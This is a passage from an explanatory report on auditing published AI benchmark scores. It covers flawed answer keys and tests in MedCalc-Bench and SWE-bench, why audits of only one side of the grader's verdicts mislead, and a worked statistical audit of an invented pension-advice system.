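The errors have several causes. In one case GPT-4 seems to have mistaken hemoglobin for albumin, and in another the code counted part of a coma score twice. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators themselves. One is a misspelling, "liver_diease", which made the code ignore liver disease when it calculated how seriously ill a patient was. A model that included the disease would get a result that differed from the answer key.

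Ye and colleagues graded four leading models' answers to the 887 questions with both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the old labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. To estimate how large this difference should be, suppose that the 601 undisputed labels are right and that the physicians' verdicts on the 50 cases are representative of all 286 disputed ones. A system that always agreed with the physicians would score 74.2% with the old labels and 91.6% with the new ones, a rise of 17.4 points. At least one model gained more, perhaps because it shares some of Gemini's mistakes or because the 50 cases aren't typical.

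Part of the rise also comes from changing what counts as success. For 66 of the 887 questions, the new label is "unknown", because the case lacks the necessary facts or the calculator doesn't suit the patient. Models now get credit for declining to answer these, which accounts for up to 7.4 points of the rise. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. To compare opioid doses, for example, an older US guideline multiplies a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12, and the current one multiplies it by 4.7. A patient taking 100 mg a day would score 1,200 under the older guideline and 470 under the current one.

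A corrected answer key can also favor a model trained on the corrected labels. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. Graded with the corrected labels, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%.

### Software tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

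In 49 of these tasks, the tests require a detail of the original fix that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", so any solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 other tasks, the tests check for something outside the issue. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had dealt with three separate issues, but the agent sees only one of them and has to pass the tests for all three. The remaining seven tasks have other flaws.

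OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

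Besides tests that are too strict, SWE-Bench Pro has tests that are too weak and let incomplete work pass. The Django test in SWE-bench Verified that tried only the password "secret" was also too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the AI agents chose them in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter flagged suspicious tasks partly from failed attempts, and a weak test produces too few failures.

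The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may have accepted incorrect solutions, or the model may have guessed the missing details or memorized them in training. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower its score.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to measure how much the strict tests lower agents' scores. Two AI judges read each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and flagged 117 as having tests that were too strict. In one, a Django date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the flagged tests, and Aggarwal and Hu ran them on patches from 30 leading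 agents. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 1,331 (61%) now passed. Counting them as correct would raise each agent's score by 6.6 to 12 points.

Those gains are an upper limit, since loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu checked for this by forcing the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of these, the patches they read had fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one.

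### Why one-sided audits mislead

An audit that checks only rejected answers can find false rejections but not false acceptances, so it can only raise a score. An audit that checks only accepted answers can only lower it. Suppose a grader accepts 70 of 100 answers, and experts then mark all 100:

| | Experts: right | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Grader rejected | 9 | 21 | 30 |
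| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Suppose a grader accepts 70 of 100 answers. If experts check only the 30 rejected answers and find nine that are right, the score rises from 70% to 79% and the grader seems too strict. If they check only the 70 accepted answers and find 14 that are wrong, the score falls to 56% and the grader seems too lenient. Even with no marking mistakes, each audit gives the wrong score because it covers only one group. Checking both groups gives 70 + 9 − 14 = 65, so the reported score was five points too high.

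More generally, let R be the reported score, x the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and y the share of rejected answers that are right. Then

corrected score = R − R × x + (1 − R) × y

When the reported score is high, a small error rate among the accepted answers can cancel the gain from a much larger error rate among the rejected ones. If a system scores 90% and half of its rejected answers are right, marking them correct adds five points. If 5.6% of its accepted answers are wrong, marking those incorrect removes about five points.

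Developers have good reason to begin with the failures, because they want to know what to fix. Failures are also a good place to look for mistakes in the key. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* with programs that name the object in a photograph. People had relabeled the 50,000 test images in the ImageNet collection and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The original label was wrong for 28% of the images that one common program failed, and for 61% of the 1,892 images that 66 programs all failed.

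The 59.4% flaw rate that OpenAI found among tasks its model often failed therefore can't be applied to the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Even if all of those were sound, 16.4% of the whole set would be flawed. Checking only failures also misses many of a benchmark's errors. The 1,892 images that every program got wrong contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels.

Guo's study also shows how far apart one-sided and two-sided corrections can be on real data. It rescored the best program on images from ImageNet-Hard, a test made of images that an earlier model had failed. When Guo accepted the correct labels but continued to accept the old ones, the program's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the correct labels, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The program had gained 26% of its former errors but lost 13% of its former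 successes. (The starting scores differ because the stricter comparison leaves out images that show none of ImageNet's objects.)

Krohn-Grimberghe's estimate for MedCalc-Bench has the same weakness as the first auditor's. A mid-range model, given the formulas, answered 902 of 1,100 questions correctly. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the other 198, and it solved 140. He attributed 19 of the remaining 58 failures to the key or the grading and found ten too ambiguous to decide. He estimates that GPT-5.2 could score between 94.7% and 97.4% on the whole test. But he didn't check the 902 accepted answers, and he assumes that GPT-5.2 would get all of those questions right. The formulas came from the benchmark's code, including its errors, so a wrong answer could be marked correct wherever the key still contained the same error.

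On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS retested only accepted patches and lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. Aggarwal and Hu retested only failed patches and raised the scores of 30 leading agents by a median of 9 points. Subtracting the second figure from the first would suggest that the original scores were between five and six points too high.

That estimate isn't reliable, because the patches that passed the loosened tests were never run against the stricter ones, and both sets of new tests have errors. In one pylint task, for example, the loosened test accepts any full file path that contains "pylint", so it would pass a patch that wrongly returns "/tmp/pylint". A reliable net figure would require running every patch, accepted or rejected, against tests that had been checked for being too strict or too loose.

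## How is an audit carried out?

An auditor first writes down the exact claim, obtains the answers and the grader, reproduces the number and runs some quick checks. The auditor then has to check accepted and rejected answers together, by the same standard, to find out what the score should have been. Finally, the auditor tests the system on new questions and publishes how much each cause contributed to the gap between the reported and remeasured scores.

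We can follow these steps with an invented system that answers questions about pension rules. An AI judge checked the system's answers to 1,000 test questions against an answer key and accepted 920 of them, so the developer reports that the system is 92% accurate.

### The claim and the records

A claim like "92% accurate on pension questions" is too vague to check. The auditor needs to know which version of the system answered which questions, how many attempts it had, which judge marked the answers, what prompt the judge was given, and what counted as right. For example, does an answer pass if it names the right rule but gets the amount wrong? Does a refusal count as a wrong answer?

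The auditor should settle these points before seeing any results, along with how many answers to check and how to resolve disagreements between experts. Researchers call this preregistration. An auditor who decides afterwards can pick whichever rule gives the widest gap, and one that sells a competing product, as Penfield Labs does, has an incentive to do so.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the records that evaluators should keep, including all the tested model's inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the versions of the model and the code, the company that served the model, and all the settings. Evaluators should also label each log as coming from a trial run or the final run. For our system, the auditor asks for all 1,000 answers and verdicts and a list of the runs that the developer discarded.

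Published scores rarely come with all the basic settings needed to repeat the run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of these settings was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

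### Why reproducing the number is not enough

An auditor can try to reproduce a score in two ways. The first is to run the grader again on the saved answers, which should give 920 acceptances, or very close to that if the judge's verdicts vary. The second is to have the system answer the questions again. If the first check reproduces the score and the second doesn't, the system may have changed, the developer may have published a lucky run, or another company may be serving the model with different settings.

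Epoch AI did the second kind of check on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, by comparing the published scores of eight leading models with the scores from its own runs.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI's run | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
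| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The seven scores that developers published themselves are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator whose results the company endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

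The check would have flagged a published score only if it differed from Epoch AI's by at least about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model. The standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions alone would produce. Because the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, much of that error should cancel out when their scores are compared. A question-by-question comparison could therefore have detected smaller differences.

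Two measurements can agree perfectly and still share a flaw, such as a wrong entry in the answer key or test questions that the model learned in training. Repeating the GPQA test of Soofi S, for example, would not have revealed the leak. Epoch AI notes that its comparison would miss a systematic bias in its own method.

GPQA is also an easy test to grade, because the answers are multiple-choice. Agreement seems to be less common elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such cases are rare, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs.

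Our auditor runs the judge again, and it accepts the same 920 answers. The reported score is therefore an accurate count of the answers the judge accepts.

### Cheap checks

Some faults show up before any expert has marked an answer. The auditor can:

- give the judge empty answers, refusals, and answers that belong to other questions, nearly all of which it should reject
- give it vague answers on the right topic and answers with one wrong detail
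- give it known right answers in unfamiliar wording
- run a do-nothing baseline and a program that copies text from the question
- recalculate the total from the categories, and look closely at any category that scores 0% or 100%

A few hours of this would have exposed the bug that gave AutoMem full marks on the adversarial questions. The network also recommends small trial runs before a full one, so that auditors catch mistakes in their own setup early.

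### Sampling accepted and rejected answers

The auditor now draws 200 of the 920 accepted answers at random and takes all 80 rejected ones. Experts find that 40 of the 200 accepted answers are wrong and 8 of the 80 rejected answers are right. The estimated accuracy is

0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.744, or 74.4%

To find the margin of error, let R be the reported score, x the share of checked acceptances that are wrong, and y the share of checked rejections that are right. The auditor checks a of the A accepted answers and b of the B rejected ones. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

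R² × (1 − a/A) × x(1 − x)/a + (1 − R)² × (1 − b/B) × y(1 − y)/b

The second half is zero here because the experts checked every rejected answer. The first half gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% interval is 74.4% plus or minus 4.5 points. This interval applies to these 1,000 answers. If the claim is about pension questions of this kind in general, the choice of questions adds uncertainty and the margin becomes 5.3 points.

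The calculation works only if the auditor drew the sample at random. Without random sampling, the 280 verdicts show only that at least 168 answers are right and at least 112 are wrong, so the true score could be anywhere from 16.8% to 88.8%. That range already excludes 92%, but the narrower interval is justified only because every accepted answer had the same chance of selection. If the developer had picked the 200 answers, the auditor could not narrow the range any further.

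By checking every rejection, the auditor gives up some precision in the total to learn more about the judge. Splitting the 280 labels in proportion, with 258 accepted and 22 rejected answers, would reduce the margin of error from 4.5 to 3.9 points. But the 22 rejections would contain only about two right answers, too few to tell how strict the judge is.

Giving every group the same number of labels can make an audit much less precise when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled from each group. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The typical error for a simple random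 sample would have been about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped a little when larger groups got more labels. It helped even though most of the models tested were overconfident, because the method uses confidence only to form the groups and estimates each group's accuracy from the labels.

An auditor can also pick out difficult answers to look for faults, but should calculate the score only from the random sample. The automatic grader that Crayton tested had an F1 score of 0.916 on the balanced sample of 288 answers, but only 0.669 on another 550 that included many difficult cases.

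### How many labels?

For a simple random sample, a margin of d on either side of a score p takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

expert labels. If the test has only N questions, the auditor needs fewer, namely n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). The table assumes that about 75% of the answers are right.

| Margin | Labels for a very large test | Labels for a test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 72 | 67 |
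| ±5 points | 288 | 224 |
| ±3 points | 800 | 445 |
| ±2 points | 1,800 | 643 |

A few hundred labels are enough to detect a gap of 15 or 20 points, but too few to tell which of two systems is better when they are two points apart.

Having experts estimate the judge's error rates and then applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to its verdicts does not always save expert labels. In our example, the judge accepts 98.9% of right answers (736 of 744) but also 72% of wrong ones (184 of 256). Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, the correction would take about 2.6 times as many expert labels as marking a random sample of answers directly.

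Choi and colleagues found that such cases are typical. They tried 56 pairings of a model with another model as its judge, and correcting the judge took fewer labels than direct marking in only six. None of those six were on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct marking. Since GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, a judge that accepted every answer would also have been about 80% accurate. The comparison understates the work of correcting a judge, because it leaves out finding enough wrong answers to label.

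### Expert marking

The experts should mark answers without seeing the judge's verdict, the name of the system or the reported score, and the auditor should shuffle accepted and rejected answers together. An expert who knows that the judge accepted an answer may look less carefully for mistakes.

Experts mark answers faster with an answer key, but they may then overlook mistakes in the key. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench first worked out the answers themselves. A reasonable compromise is to have experts judge each answer without the key, then recheck the ones where their verdict conflicts with it.

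Two experts should mark at least some of the same answers, because qualified people also disagree. Suppose two pension advisers each mark the 200 accepted answers:

| | Second expert: right | Second expert: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: right | 150 | 10 |
| First expert: wrong | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since both call most answers right. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

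kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each expert marks 80% of the answers as correct, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are right. If the two experts each called 10 of the 200 answers wrong, with no overlap, they would agree on 90% of the answers, yet kappa would be −0.05. The auditor should publish the full table of verdicts as well as kappa.

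In our example, a third expert settles the 20 disagreements and finds ten of the answers wrong, which brings the total to 40 wrong answers. If the third expert had judged all 20 right, the estimated accuracy would have been 79.0%; if all 20 wrong, 69.8%. The disagreements could shift the score about as much as sampling error. If the experts disagree because the rules are unclear, publishing both ends of the range is more honest than publishing a single figure.

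High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because experts can share a misconception. Crayton's two raters agreed on 94 of 96 answers, with a kappa of 0.96, but both were language models. Auditors can test human markers by including some answers whose correctness is beyond dispute. METR's study of maintainers similarly included patches that projects had already merged.

### Labels for tuning and labels for testing

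The developer of our system will probably want to repair the judge by rewriting its prompt until it agrees with the experts. The labels used for this can't also show how good the repaired judge is.

The network gives a similar rule for tuning a tested model's prompts and settings. It suggests looking at two to five questions first, using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

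An auditor should be wary of copying these proportions. With 280 expert labels, a final test on a quarter of them would use 70. If the repaired judge agreed with the experts on 63 of those, the 95% interval for its agreement would run from 81% to 95%, too wide to be very informative. It would usually be better to tune the judge on a small part of the labels and test it on most of them. An auditor who only wants to measure the score, not improve the judge, can use all the labels for the estimate.

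### New questions from real use

The experts' figure of 74.4% applies only to the developer's test. To learn how well the system answers customers, the auditor draws 300 questions at random from those customers have asked, leaving out any that the developer used to build or tune the system. Experts judge 198 of the answers correct, or 66%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Experts need to mark these answers too, because the old judge, with the same error rates, would accept about 90% of them. A developer who tried the system on new questions but kept the old judge would see the score fall by only two points and might conclude that it holds up well in real use.

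A random sample of real use can contain very few of the cases that matter most. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a memory test built from ten people's real conversations with an AI companion. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40 (3.4%) needed anything from outside the current thread. Looking only at the most recent messages found the needed one 95.9% of the time overall, but 2.2% of the time when it was far back. *RealCompanion* therefore adds a second group of messages that do need the past, and uses only the random sample to estimate how common such messages are. An auditor can do the same with rare but serious pension questions, and report the score on them separately.

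*RealCompanion* also shows that real data can be narrow. Two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages, so a random sample of messages would mostly cover two relationships. If a few customers ask most of the pension questions, the auditor should sample customers first and then their questions.

### Dividing the gap

The gap is 92 − 66, or 26 points. The grader accounts for 17.6 of these, because the questions and answers stayed the same while the verdicts changed. Changing the questions accounts for the other 8.4. With these sample sizes, the 8.4 has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so we can be fairly sure that the new questions lowered the score, but we can't be sure by how much.

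The 17.6 points count as a corrected error only if the experts applied the developer's own definition of a right answer. Suppose the experts rejected 12 of the 40 wrong answers only for stating the rule without the amount, which the developer had never promised to include. Then 5.5 of the 17.6 points would come from a stricter standard of success. To find out, the auditor has the experts record why they rejected each answer.

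The 8.4 points mix leakage, difficulty and subject, and separating them takes further measurements. For leakage, the auditor can commission a twin of the old test and have experts mark the system's answers to it. For subject, the auditor can reweight the results to match the topics customers ask about. Whatever remains is due to harder or less clearly worded questions, and an unexposed reference system could help to confirm that. The results might look like this:

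| Measurement | Score | Fall | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 92.0% | | |
| Same answers, marked by experts | 74.4% | 17.6 points | Grader |
| Twin of the old test | 72.0% | 2.4 points | Leakage and tuning |
| Twin, reweighted to customers' topics | 69.5% | 2.5 points | Subject |
| Customers' own questions | 66.0% | 3.5 points | Difficulty and wording |

Few auditors could do this, because experts would have to mark about 2,600 answers on each of the two tests to tell a fall of 2.4 points from chance. The causes can also interact, so taking the steps in another order could give somewhat different figures. Most auditors would do better to publish the 8.4 points as one combined figure, together with any direct evidence of leakage, than to divide it into parts that are mostly noise.

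### When the auditor has less access

Many people who want to check a score have only the score. They can still check whether the percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions, whether the category scores add up to the total, and whether the result exceeds what a faulty answer key should allow. Our system's score of 92% has a margin of 1.7 points from the choice of questions, but readers can't tell from the score alone that the judge accepts 72% of wrong answers.

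An outsider who has the questions, answers and verdicts can do the expert marking and arrive at the 74.4% without access to the system. These records are therefore the most useful thing a developer can release. However, the outsider can't tell from them whether the system had seen the questions before, or whether the developer chose the best of several runs.

An outsider who can run the system can test it on new questions, repeat the old ones and measure how much the score varies. Searching directly for leaked test questions also requires the training data, and judging the effect of tuning requires a record of the versions that the developer tried. Outsiders can run many commercial systems, but few companies would give them the training data or that record.

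### What to publish

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, issued draft guidance on evaluating language models in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft's reporting practices, which include stating the uncertainty, qualifying claims, and considering whether to release results for each question. The draft treats publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

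The Princeton researchers also ask for several runs of each task, with the variation reported task by task, because an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails a different 30% each time. They found that errors in an answer key can distort other measures even more than they distort accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

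*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, November 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's move away from SWE-bench Verified and then from SWE-Bench Pro. He writes that both times OpenAI published its conclusion but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check which tasks are broken. He wants the same rule for companies' private tests, such as the internal coding test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the test's contents.

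| Source | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Uncertainty, details of the run, results for each question, qualified claims |
| International Network | Full logs of answers and verdicts, versions and settings, a check of the judge against people on a representative sample |
| Ganhotra | How people reviewed the test, hidden requirements, leakage checks, remaining uncertainty, a second score on any cleaner part |
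| Reuel and colleagues | A record linking each score to the exact test, part and scoring rule, with the settings and who reported it |

The proposals complement one another. Most of Ganhotra's disclosures describe the test, so they would help expose a bad answer key but might not reveal that a developer's own judge is too lenient. The network's check of the judge would reveal that. However, the network asks evaluators to keep their logs but doesn't say they should publish them. Results for each question matter most for an audit because they let other people mark the answers again.

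All of this is voluntary, and some of it doesn't cover whole systems. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents templates drafted for NIST that cover models and datasets. It leaves out complete AI systems because documentation practices for those are less mature. A template for the model alone would miss much of what determines our pension system's score.

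A useful statement about the pension system would be short. It would give the reported score of 92%, the 74.4% that experts gave the same answers, and the 66% they gave its answers to customers' questions, each with its margin of error. It would also give the number of labels, how often the experts agreed, the definition of a right answer, and the system's version. The answers and verdicts would be available to anyone who wanted to repeat the marking.

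### Cost and secrecy

Expert time is the main expense. Suppose a pension adviser needs ten minutes per answer and charges $100 an hour. Having two advisers mark all 580 answers and a third settle disagreements on a tenth of them would cost about $20,300. If one adviser marked everything and a second marked only a random 100, the cost would fall to about $11,300, and the auditor could still estimate how often they disagree. This is not a large sum for a product that gives pension advice, but the developer of a free program may not be able to afford it.

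A pilot is often enough to decide whether to continue the audit. Marking 50 randomly chosen acceptances would cost about $830. If ten were wrong, the 95% interval for the judge's error rate among acceptances would run from 11% to 33%, so the true score would be below 90% even if every rejected answer were right. Finding no errors would be weaker evidence, because up to 7% of the acceptances could still be wrong and the score could be more than six points too high.

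New questions are also expensive, and they lose much of their value once used. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the auditor can ask the developer not to store the questions, but should still treat them as used and keep others for the next audit. Experts can leak questions too, for instance by pasting one into a chatbot to check a rule.

Keeping questions secret makes the audit harder to check. One solution is for an outside body to hold them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program, tests models on data they have not seen, using common measures and scoring (Defense One, 2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it wouldn't yet help a developer of pension software. A private auditor can let a second auditor inspect the questions in confidence, publish the verdicts without the questions, and release the questions once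 nobody needs them for testing. The auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test, so anyone can later confirm that the questions were not swapped after the results came in.
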